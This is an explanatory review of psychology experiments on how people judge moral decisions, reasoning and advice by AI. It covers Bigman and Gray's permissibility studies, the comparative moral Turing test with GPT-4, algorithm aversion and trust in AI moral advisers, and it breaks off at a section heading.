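# How people judge moral decisions and moral reasoning by AI, with and without knowing the source

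## What the studies measure

Most studies of how people judge artificial intelligence (AI) in moral matters are psychology experiments. Researchers give volunteers a moral problem and a response to it, which may be a decision, reasoning or advice. They vary whether the response comes from a machine or a person, or what the volunteers know about its source, then collect ratings. The problems range from imminent car crashes to letters sent to a newspaper's ethics columnist.

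Two findings from this research seem to clash. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported that Americans and Canadians found it less acceptable for a machine than for a human to make life-and-death decisions in driving, medicine, the law and war. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reported that American adults rated moral reasoning by GPT-4 above moral reasoning by university students, before anyone told them that a machine had written any of it. GPT-4, developed by OpenAI, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

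The two findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Bigman and Gray asked who should have the power to decide, and their participants knew they were judging an imaginary machine. Aharoni and colleagues asked which of two paragraphs was better, and their participants read real AI output without knowing that an AI had produced it. Because the studies differ in several ways, attributing the gap between their results to any one difference would require further experiments.

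### Three questions

Some studies measure whether people find it acceptable for a machine to make moral decisions. In Bigman and Gray's first study, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or "an autonomous computer program" would make them. They then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether it was "appropriate" for that driver or program "to make these decisions". Two other items asked whether the driver or program should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Together, the three answers give a permissibility rating, a score for how acceptable it is that a particular human or machine makes a certain decision. A participant may give the program a low rating because they expect it to decide badly, or because they think a person should answer for a death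 whatever the program decides, and the rating does not distinguish between these reasons.

Other researchers ask people whose reasoning is better. Aharoni and colleagues showed participants pairs of short passages explaining why an act is wrong, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. A typical question was "Which responder is more morally virtuous?", with the options Response A, Response B and no preference. Participants were also asked which response they agreed with more, which is slightly different because someone can agree with a conclusion and still think little of the person who argued for it. No question in this part concerned authority, so a participant could prefer the AI's passage every time and still believe that no AI should sentence the robber.

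The remaining question is whose advice people would seek or accept. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) took dilemmas from Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, "The Ethicist", and compared his replies with GPT-4's. They told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of their business school, that raters scored from one to seven how useful "this advice will be to you". But the raters were online volunteers, MBA students and a panel of experts, who were judging advice on someone else's problem.

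Finding advice useful is different from accepting it or seeking it. *Justification optional* measured acceptance in an experiment with 1,269 participants, testing whether advice shifted their own judgement of a dilemma. A person may find a machine's answer useful when a researcher shows it to them but never think of asking for one at home.

Even one person's answers to the three questions need not agree. Bigman and Gray found that people objected less to machines when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. So results about advice are poor evidence of whether people would let a machine decide, and vice versa.

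### Two senses of algorithm aversion

The usual name for a preference against machines is algorithm aversion, and researchers use it for two things.

The narrow sense goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They used the files of real past applicants, which included test scores and interview quality, to forecast each applicant's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and then saw how each applicant had actually done, another saw the model's forecasts alongside the actual results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Every participant then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus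 for all of the ten forecasts that followed. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. Participants who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Algorithm aversion in this sense means rejecting an algorithm that performs better, and one can calculate its cost in dollars.

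*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) defines algorithm aversion even more narrowly, as rejecting an algorithm despite knowing that it is better. Participants chose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of doing a job successfully and a human expert with a 60% chance, and they earned €4 if the job succeeded. Choosing the expert therefore reduced their expected earnings from €2.80 to €2.40, whether the job was forecasting the weather or assessing the files of a criminal case.

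The broad sense does not require the algorithm to be better. Filiz and colleagues collected definitions from about two dozen papers, and several cover general disapproval of algorithms or a preference for human advice. Under one definition, people show aversion when they discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a human. Researchers have conflated the two senses. In a footnote that Filiz and colleagues quote, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that others cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

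The narrow sense is hard to apply to morality because it requires true answers to score judgments against. In the admissions experiment, each applicant had a true percentile, which existed before anyone made a forecast and did not depend on anyone's opinion. The parole decision in one of Bigman and Gray's scenarios depends on the convict's remorse, criminal history, efforts at rehabilitation and likelihood of further crimes, and also on the victims' emotional testimony. Part of this decision is a forecast, which one can check by releasing prisoners and counting who reoffends. An algorithm could be demonstrably better than a parole board at that part. But counting who reoffends will not show how much weight the victims' testimony should have had against a given risk. Two boards with the same perfect forecast could still disagree about whom to release, and there is no list of true answers to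 score them against.

Fixing the outcome of a decision does not supply the missing score either. In another of Bigman and Gray's scenarios, a child will probably be paralysed for life unless he has an operation, which has a 5% chance of killing him. His parents cannot be reached. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate, and the child dies in both versions. This is a sensible control because participants can no longer rate the machine lower for a worse result they imagine. But it does not make the machine better than the doctor, so a participant who prefers the doctor loses nothing measurable. The death also does not show that operating was a mistake, since the risk of it was only 5%.

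People's ratings can stand in for the score only if readers tend to like answers because they are right. On that assumption, if readers who do not know the author prefer the machine's answer and readers who do know prefer the human's, the second group may be rejecting a better answer. Research using business students' percentiles did not need this assumption.

Most of the moral studies, then, can establish algorithm aversion only in the broad sense of preferring a human to an algorithm as judge or adviser, whether or not the algorithm is any good. Bigman and Gray define their own term this way, as seeing moral decisions by machines as less acceptable than those of adult humans. Showing that this preference is a mistake would require a separate argument.

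### The moral Turing test and its comparative version

Philosophers had already faced this lack of a score when they asked how to tell whether a machine was a moral agent. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) looked for a way to tell without first settling which ethical theory is true. They borrowed from the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A moral Turing test restricts the conversation to morality. If judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion.

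Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a variant based on conduct instead of talk. Judges would read pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to the agent's identity removed. They saw a flaw in requiring the machine to be indistinguishable from a human, since it might stand out by consistently acting better than a human in the same situation. If it returned every lost wallet, including the ones most people would keep, judges would soon learn to spot it, and it would fail the test because it was more honest than most people.

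In the comparative moral Turing test, judges say whether one agent is less moral than the other instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if judges do not rate it as less moral than the human, so a tie is enough, and doing better than the human no longer counts against it.

As far as Aharoni and colleagues knew, no one had systematically tried either version of the test before. Their tests differ from the originals in three ways that affect how to interpret the result. Judges read ten fixed pairs of passages instead of holding a conversation. The researchers did not instruct GPT-4 to pose as a human, as a traditional Turing test might, and doing so would have made it harder to detect. Their comparative test used written reasons, whereas Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed comparing actions. GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the other, a combination the three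 philosophers had allowed for. People may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, but there are other possible explanations.

Both tests depend on the judges' own moral views. A machine could fail the comparative version by giving a correct but unpopular answer, and a fluent speaker without scruples, human or artificial, could pass any version that consists only of talk. Philosophers still disagree about whether passing shows anything about moral agency. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own in a 2024 paper, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

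### Imagined machines and real text

The word "machine" refers to very different things in these experiments. Bigman and Gray's participants only read a sentence or two about a computer program in a car, about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making", or about HealthComp, the system that decides on the child's operation. HealthComp was described as having a great capacity for rational thinking but "totally lacking in emotional compassion". The researchers later repeated one of the studies, on a military drone, without language of this kind. Neither CompNet nor HealthComp gave reasons that participants could judge. Participants rated an idea of a machine, which they had to fill in from films, the news and whatever computers they had used.

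The later studies showed people text that an LLM had actually written. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, participants could read and judge GPT-4's explanation that a robber had violated his victim's right to safety. This evidence is firmer in one respect, because participants judged real output, but it is also narrower. The ratings apply to particular passages that one model wrote in answer to one prompt, and a different model or a longer answer might be rated higher or lower. The ratings also leave out most of what people may fear in a machine with power, because the passages only discuss moral cases and don't affect anyone in them.

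### What raters know, and what they compare

A blind rating is a judgement of a text's quality by someone who has not been told who or what wrote it. Aharoni and colleagues showed participants the passages without names. After the quality ratings, they asked participants to guess which group had written the passages, from a list of high-school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students and "some other source". They left computers off the list to avoid suggesting that a computer might be the source. They then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked which one. If they had revealed this at the start, the ratings would have mixed opinions of the text with opinions of computers.

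In a labelled design, the reader sees a source label, which says whether a human or an AI wrote the text. This design is most useful when the text stays the same and only the label changes, at random, because any difference in the ratings must then come from the label. This can mean telling some participants something false. *Justification optional* used this method to vary whether people believed their advice came from a chatbot or another human. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Meincke and Terwiesch, with Gideon Nave, have since published a paper in *Scientific Reports* on disclosure and trust in AI's ethical advice.

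Researchers can also leave texts unlabeled and ask readers who they think wrote them. The reader's guess, correct or not, is the believed source, and researchers can then check whether people agree less with texts they think a machine wrote. But the guesses are not randomly assigned, so lower agreement doesn't show that the belief caused it. A reader who dislikes an answer because it sounds cold may guess that a machine wrote it, in which case the dislike led to the belief.

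In a between-subject comparison, each participant sees only one version. Bigman and Gray's volunteers rated either the driver or the program, and the researchers compared the two groups' averages. Participants don't see the contrast, so it is harder for them to guess what the study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. But a 3 for a computer and a 3 for a doctor come from different people, who may have used different standards.

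In a within-subject comparison, the same person judges both the human's answer and the AI's. This design cancels out the difference between strict and lenient raters, and Aharoni and colleagues used it for their pairs of paragraphs. But the result is only relative, so someone who picks GPT-4's paragraph in all ten pairs may still think all twenty paragraphs are poor. Terwiesch and Meincke had one group of raters score the usefulness of advice from one to seven and another group choose between Appiah's reply and GPT-4's, shown side by side.

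## Scenario experiments on whether machines may make moral decisions

Bigman and Gray ran nine main studies with similar designs. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In most of the studies, one group rated a human decision-maker and the other rated a machine, with about 120 people in each group. They registered their plans for most of the studies before collecting data, and excluded participants who could not say afterwards who had made the decision.

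### Driving and parole

In the driving study, 242 people each rated how permissible it is for either a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The average rating was 4.33 out of 5 for the driver and 2.80 for the program. The gap was 1.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the driver group would give a higher rating than a random person from the program group about 87% of the time.

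However, the program's score of 2.80 is only a little below the midpoint of the scale. Much of the gap between the program and the human driver comes from how readily participants accepted the driver. Human drivers already made these decisions everywhere in 2018, so the study compared a familiar arrangement with a new one as well as a human with a machine.

The gap was about the same size for parole. 241 people saw a picture of either a state committee or CompNet, the government supercomputer, and read how parole decisions are made. Ratings averaged 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for CompNet (d = 1.61). Some of this gap may reflect the committee's qualifications, because participants read that it consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while CompNet's description didn't suggest any knowledge of parole.

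Neither study included a decision without moral content, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test whether the objection is specific to morality. Someone who rated CompNet 2 for parole decisions might give it the same rating for drawing up a school timetable.

### Fixing the decision and its outcome

The driving and parole scenarios don't include a specific decision, so participants may have imagined the machine doing badly. In Studies 3 to 6, Bigman and Gray addressed this by describing the human and the machine as making the same decision, with the same outcome.

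Study 3 used the scenario of the injured child, who dies in an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. Among 240 participants, the average rating was 2.81 when Dr. Jones decided to operate and 1.91 when HealthComp did (d = 0.79). Participants rated even the doctor below the midpoint, perhaps because the child died or because his parents had no say.

Study 4 gave 242 participants a scenario in which a US military drone over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. The colonel scored 2.97 and CompNet 1.69, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

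Dietvorst and colleagues found that forecasting errors turn people against a machine more than against a person. A disaster might do the same, so in Study 5 Bigman and Gray gave 485 people the drone scenario with one of two endings. The missile either killed the children, as before, or killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few civilians. Success raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08. Averaged across both endings, the colonel scored 3.53 and CompNet 1.90, and this gap did not differ reliably between endings. If the groups were about equal in size, these averages imply a rating of roughly 3.2 for the colonel when the missile killed the four children and 2.3 for CompNet when it killed the terrorist.

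Even the successful strike injured bystanders, so Study 6 used the operation again, this time with a wholly good outcome in which Jason lives and regains control over his body. The scenario also no longer described anyone's capacity for emotion. The 239 participants gave Dr. Jones an average rating of 3.43 and HealthComp 2.71 (d = 0.62).

If people still prefer the doctor after an identical good result, their preference cannot come only from expecting a bad result for that patient. But the permissibility items were about whether the decider should make "these decisions", in the plural, so a participant who knew that Jason recovered could still object to HealthComp because they expected it to do worse with future patients. Since 95% of patients survive the operation, one success is little evidence of either decider's good judgement. Ruling out worries about future patients would require telling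 participants how often each decider succeeds, which did not happen until Study 9.

### The mind-perception account

Bigman and Gray attribute the objection to mind perception, which is how far people see another being, in this case a machine, as having a mind. Psychologists usually divide it into two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience is the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as pain. Gray, Young and Waytz argued earlier, in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), that judgements of right and wrong depend on these perceptions. Bigman and Gray add that people also use them to judge who should be allowed to decide what is right.

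The reason agency would matter is easy to see. People blame children less because they think children are less able to plan and foresee consequences. The reason experience would matter is less obvious, since a being's capacity to suffer normally bears on whether others should protect it and doesn't obviously qualify it to make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray argue that experience matters for these decisions too, because moral judgement draws on empathy, which a being without feelings lacks.

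They measured both dimensions by asking participants to rate how capable the decider was of various things, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). In the parole study, six items covered agency, such as having foresight, and six covered experience, such as feeling guilt. The committee averaged 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while CompNet averaged 2.73 and 1.20. Participants saw CompNet as a fairly poor thinker that felt almost nothing, though no one had told them it lacked feelings.

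People see newer systems in much the same way. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI as having low to moderate agency and little experience. People also tend to see LLMs as having moderate agency and minimal experience, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*.

### How the mediation analysis works

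Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to test whether these perceptions could account for the objection. This technique divides the difference between two groups into parts associated with other measured variables and a part left over. They applied it, for example, to their repeat of the drone study, which presented the failed strike to 243 participants without mentioning anyone's capacity for reason or compassion.

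The analysis is meant to explain why the colonel's permissibility rating (2.77) was 1.12 points higher than CompNet's (1.65). Participants also rated CompNet lower than the colonel on perceived mind, by 1.14 points for agency (2.39 against 3.53) and 1.97 points for experience (1.08 against 3.05).

The third step is a regression that predicts each person's permissibility rating from the decider they read about and their ratings of its agency and experience. The published results imply that, for a given decider, permissibility is about 0.37 points higher for each extra point of perceived agency when experience is held constant, and about 0.27 points higher for each extra point of perceived experience when agency is held constant.

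Multiplying gives the two parts:

- agency: 1.14 × 0.37 ≈ 0.42 points
- experience: 1.97 × 0.27 ≈ 0.54 points

Together they account for 0.96 of the 1.12 points, which leaves 0.16.

The researchers used bootstrapping to check whether the parts were due to chance. They drew 5,000 random samples from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result for each sample. A part counts as statistically significant if the middle 95% of its recalculated values excludes zero. Both parts were significant, and the leftover 0.16 was indistinguishable from zero.

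The table shows the results of the same arithmetic for all the studies with this analysis, in points on the five-point scale. (The published coefficients are half as large because Bigman and Gray coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1, two units apart.) An asterisk marks a part that was indistinguishable from zero.

| Scenario | Gap in permissibility | Through agency | Through experience | Left over |
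|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, child dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32* |
| Drone, children die | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22* |
| Drone, children die, compassion not mentioned | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16* |
| Drone, both endings | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36* | −0.30* |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. A minus sign in the last column means the analysis predicts that participants would have rated the machine slightly higher than the doctor if they had seen the two minds as equal.

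Perceived mind accounts for a good part of the gap in every row, but the shares explained by agency and by experience vary a lot. In every study except the parole one, the estimate for experience is less precise than the estimate for agency, as expected when almost everyone gives the machine the same very low score for feeling. In the parole study the estimate for agency is less precise, so the two labels may have been swapped in print. Either way, perceived mind leaves a substantial part of the parole gap unexplained, so something else must also be involved. One candidate is the expectation that machines judge only by consequences, which Myers and Everett report for AI advisers in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*.

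### Whether perceived mind is the cause

Random assignment determined which decider each participant read about, but not how much mind they saw in it, which weakens the causal claim. People who dislike computers may give them low ratings on any question. Permissibility and perceived mind would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Approving of a decider could also lead people to see more mind in it. Study 5 hints at this, since participants attributed more mind to the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56). A successful strike may be some evidence of good planning, but it isn't evidence that an officer or a computer can feel pain. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* offers another hint. Its participants generally saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI, but in one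 experiment the difference disappeared when both decided to save the person in the car. If the mind people see in a machine depends on what it has just decided, their ratings of its mind can't serve as a fixed starting point for explaining their view of the decision.

The scenarios in Studies 3 to 5 also denied the machine any compassion and credited the doctor or colonel with a great capacity for it, which made the difference that the researchers thought was important hard to miss. The repeat of the drone study left out these descriptions and still found a gap of 1.12 points, compared with 1.28 before, so the wording did not create the objection. It may have exaggerated the role of feeling, though. The part of the gap attributed to experience fell from 0.86 to 0.54 in the drone scenario. In the surgery scenario it fell from 0.74 to 0.36 and was no longer significant, although the ending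 of that scenario had also changed.

A better test is to vary how much feeling people see in a machine and see whether they object to it less. In Study 8, 240 people read the surgery scenario and listened to a recording of HealthComp. One group heard it describe itself as devoid of emotions in an expressionless computer voice, while the other heard it describe itself as able to feel emotions in an expressive voice. The average rating for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

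In this study's mediation analysis, the higher ratings for agency and experience predicted an increase in permissibility of about 0.56 points, but a remaining negative effect of 0.42 points cancelled most of it. Bigman and Gray suggest that the emotional machine caused the unease people feel at a machine that seems almost human, which psychologists call the uncanny valley. This is plausible because, as *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains, people expect machines to compute and plan but regard feeling as distinctively human, so a machine that seems to feel conflicts with their idea of a machine. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, report that a robot's appearance also affects how people judge its moral choices.

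But there is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve unease. People who like computers may rate them higher on everything, so perceived mind and permissibility would rise together across participants. An expressive voice could then raise ratings of mind without making anyone like computers more, and permissibility would stay the same. Because the analysis treats higher ratings of mind as a cause of permissibility, it predicts an increase, and when none appears, it attributes the shortfall to a separate negative effect of the voice. Study 8 fits this explanation as well as it fits the uncanny valley, and the published article reports no measure of unease that could distinguish between them.

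The study was also a weak test because few people believed the recording. Even the emotional version of HealthComp scored below 2 for experience, while participants in Study 6 gave Dr. Jones 4.03. How people would treat a machine they believed had feelings is unknown, and Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive.

Their best causal evidence comes from a study with no machine in it. They told 485 people about a drone strike ordered by Colonel Jones, and randomly described him as high or low in agency and as high or low in experience (the ability to feel). Permissibility was 3.27 when his agency was high and 2.71 when it was low, and 3.24 when his experience was high and 2.76 when it was low. Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, these differences show that perceived mind affected whom people would allow to decide. However, a colonel without feelings is disturbing,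 possibly a psychopath, whereas lacking feelings is normal for a computer. People may therefore hold the lack of feeling against the colonel for reasons that don't apply to the machine.

Other researchers have directly varied how people perceive machines' minds, but they did not measure objections to machines making moral decisions. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played games for money with bots described as more or less able to think (agency) and to feel (experience). The descriptions of agency affected how far people trusted a bot, and the descriptions of experience affected how generous they were towards it. Letting a machine decide about surgery seems closer to trusting it than to giving it money, so persuading people that a machine thinks well might reduce their objection more than persuading them that it feels. Study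 6, where only agency accounted for a significant part of the gap, is consistent with this.

### Leaving the last word to a human

In the remaining studies, Bigman and Gray looked for arrangements that people would object to less. In Study 7, they asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones and 64 chose Dr. Jones advised by HealthComp. So 96 wanted a human to make the final decision, but 68 wanted the machine involved.

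This result does not show that people trusted HealthComp's moral judgement. An advised doctor has everything an unadvised doctor has, plus a second opinion he can ignore. People could choose that option because they expected HealthComp to estimate risks well, while leaving it entirely to Dr. Jones to decide whether the risk was worth taking. It is harder to say why the 32 who refused even the advice did so, but they may have feared that he would defer to it.

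Human control did not always make people more willing to let machines decide. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) used surveys of 296 people to ask whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, from choosing advertisements to sentencing criminals. Some participants were told that humans could override the computer and others that they could not, but this made no significant difference to their answers in any of the three surveys.

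An override gives the human less authority than Dr. Jones has in Study 7, because the computer still decides unless somebody steps in, whereas Dr. Jones makes every decision. Kramer and colleagues also told each participant about only one arrangement, while participants in Study 7 saw all the options and could see exactly what the human's authority added.

Another way to limit a machine is to have humans make the rules and let the machine apply them. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, described a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. They asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers favoured the AI. When the company had already adopted outside rules and only needed someone to uphold them, people were close to indifferent,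 with an average of 46.9. When the company needed someone to decide the rules, the average fell to 34.5, which leaned clearly towards the human.

### Success rates, and comparing the deciders side by side

The most straightforward argument for letting a machine make moral decisions should be that it performs better. In Study 9, Bigman and Gray tested this argument in two ways and got very different results.

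In one version, 201 people chose whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should decide about the operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose HealthComp, so most people would let a machine make this decision if it performed well enough. The other 28% chose the doctor despite a failure rate five times as high (25% versus 5%). They had seen both success rates, so their choice is algorithm aversion even in the narrow sense.

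The other version had 482 participants, and each of them rated only one decider. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They then read about either Dr. Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Across both rates the doctor averaged 2.94 and HealthComp 2.49, and the success rate had no significant effect. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

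The published article misstates the size of the gap between doctor and machine in this version. It gives a partial eta squared of 0.34, which would mean that the type of decider accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The correct figure follows from the test result printed beside it, F(1, 405) = 14.36:

14.36 / (14.36 + 405) ≈ 0.034

That is about 3%, a tenth of the printed value. The difference between doctor and machine is real but small, much smaller than in the driving and parole studies.

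"No significant effect" may also be a little too strong as a summary of the success rates. If the groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that HealthComp's rating rose from about 2.35 with a 75% success rate to 2.63 with 95%. With roughly a hundred people in each group, a rise of this size is hard to distinguish from chance. The same calculation puts the doctor about 0.6 points ahead of HealthComp when both succeeded 75% of the time. This partly answers the worry about future patients, because participants had been told that HealthComp would do as well with them as the doctor would, though they may not have believed the figure.

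A 20-point advantage in success raised support for HealthComp from 7% to 72% in one version but had little effect in the other. Bigman and Gray attribute the difference to whether people saw the options together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation), which earlier research had shown can reverse preferences. It is hard to convert a 95% success rate into a rating on a five-point scale, but easy to see that it is higher than 75%.

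Missing information cannot fully explain this, because the people who rated HealthComp alone also knew that the average doctor succeeded 75% of the time. They could have made the comparison but did not need to. Someone choosing between two deciders needs a reason, and the success rate is an obvious one.

Participants also answered different questions in the two versions. In one they chose who should decide, and in the other they rated how acceptable it was for a particular decider to do so. A participant who thinks that nobody should operate on a child without his parents' consent might rate both the doctor and the machine at 2 but, if asked to choose, would sensibly pick the one that saves more children. The 72% therefore doesn't measure how many people found it acceptable for HealthComp to decide, and the flat ratings don't show that people were indifferent to the extra lives saved. To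 separate the effect of seeing both deciders from the effect of having to choose, researchers would need a group that saw both and rated each.

Kramer and colleagues found a similar pattern with kidney exchanges, which match patients with compatible donors. They asked people whether humans or computers should run an exchange, gave them an article about the process, and asked again. People who learned only that computers were believed to have higher success rates did not reliably shift towards computers. In a later experiment, 154 people each considered several hypothetical situations with different evidence about the computers, and the same claim about success clearly shifted them towards computers. Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who hear a single fact in a machine's favour wonder what information is missing.

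In their online supplement, Bigman and Gray also report an experiment in which people often chose a machine over a human to make a medical decision. They call the results somewhat ambiguous and say they included the experiment to avoid leaving an inconvenient study unpublished. Their one-sentence summary says people chose the machine "despite the cost-saving benefits of choosing a machine". This makes little sense, since saving money is a reason to choose the machine, and the sentence may have swapped the human and the machine. If the sentence is correct as printed, people accepted a machine making a moral decision when it was cheaper, and their objection to such machines is easier to overcome than the main studies suggest.

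How people encounter the machine determines which of the two results in Study 9 is a better guide to public opinion. A hospital board deciding whether to buy HealthComp would compare its record with that of the doctors, much like the participants who had to choose. A parent who learns from a news story that a computer decided to operate on a child is in the other position, judging a single decider. Study 9 suggests that including both success rates in the story might do little to change the parent's mind.

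## Other explanations of the objection, and cases where it is weak

In Bigman and Gray's parole study, perceived mind accounted for only about 60% of the gap between the committee and CompNet. Other researchers have tried to explain the objection by how people think machines reach decisions, or by what respondents stand to gain. Some have also found situations in which people barely object to the machine, or even prefer it.

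### Machines that weigh only outcomes

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people expect algorithms to maximise, which means choosing whichever option should produce the most of a measurable outcome set in advance. This resembles consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Many people think that some acts, such as lying or harming an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best result. They might be happy for a maximiser to choose their route to work but not to decide who gets medicine.

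This would explain why people rated Dr. Jones above HealthComp even when both chose the same operation and the child recovered in both cases. People may have assumed that HealthComp had only done a calculation.

To test whether people expect algorithms to maximise, Dietvorst and Bartels gave each of 707 people one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, from whom to send advertisements to whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Participants rated how much an employee and an algorithm would each rely on maximising, for example "by considering data alone". The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher than the employee on a five-point scale, and the difference was about the same for all seven decisions. So people expect algorithms to maximise whether or not the decision is a moral one.

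Whether they mind depends on the decision. Another 706 people imagined that their insurer was handing one of the seven decisions to an algorithm, and said how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The averages ran from 1.81 for advertisements to 3.38 for prescriptions. They were higher for decisions that people connected with their moral convictions (r = 0.93 across the seven averages) and lower where people found maximising acceptable (r = −0.96). Correlations between a few averages are usually stronger than those between individual answers, and among individuals both were moderate, at a little over 0.4 in size. Nobody in this study considered handing the decision to a new human employee either, so some of the worry about prescriptions may have been about any change in who decides.

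Study 4 included that comparison. Participants read that the employee who decided which prescriptions to cover had been promoted, and that a new employee or an algorithm would take over. Half of them also read that the company would train the replacement to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes". The table shows how likely participants were to switch insurers, among the 1,500 who passed the comprehension questions.

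| Replacement | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training added 0.56 points for the employee but only 0.17 for the algorithm, as we would expect if people already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. This cut the gap between the two from 0.81 to 0.42, so about half the objection remained when both had the same instructions. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect even a trained employee to consider other things, such as moral rules. They did not test this, and the remaining half could just as well come from differences in how much of a mind people perceive in the employee and the algorithm.

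Another problem with the insurance example is that the company never said what it would maximise, and a customer might reasonably guess profit. Participants may have objected to an insurer putting money before patients, which a consequentialist who cares about patients would also condemn. Researchers could test the objection better by telling participants that the decision-maker maximises patients' health.

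### Advisers who would sacrifice one person to save several

Myers and Everett avoided this problem by using dilemmas about lives. In their first study, 1,008 British participants read dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, and then recommendations from either two human advisers or two AI advisers. One adviser gave utilitarian advice, recommending the killing because it would have better consequences overall. (Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism that counts everyone's welfare.) The other advised against it, saying that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. The human and AI advisers gave these reasons in the same words.

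Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and would blame a person more for following their advice. The difference in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each participant agreed with the advice. Participants also distrusted utilitarian advisers, both human and AI, when one person's death was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it.

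In a later study, Myers and Everett found that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions. If that expectation were the main reason people distrust an AI adviser, an adviser that defied it by refusing to sacrifice anyone should have regained much of the lost trust. But the AI's disadvantage in trust did not differ significantly between advice for and against sacrificing someone, although the difference was close to significant (p = 0.059).

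People may not have taken an AI adviser's answer to one problem as a guide to its answer on the next. Myers and Everett also asked participants whether they expected to agree with the adviser on a different moral problem. The more people agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again, but this did not hold for AI advisers. The evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.031). If the difference is real, it complements the finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake, because it suggests they also give an algorithm less credit for good answers.

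The preference for human advisers extends beyond Britain and North America. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. The effect of utilitarian advice seems at odds with Dietvorst and Bartels's Study 4, in which people distinguished less between human and machine once they knew that both would maximise. Despite trusting the AI less, participants in the 12-country study still moved their own judgements towards its advice.

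### The wish for discretion

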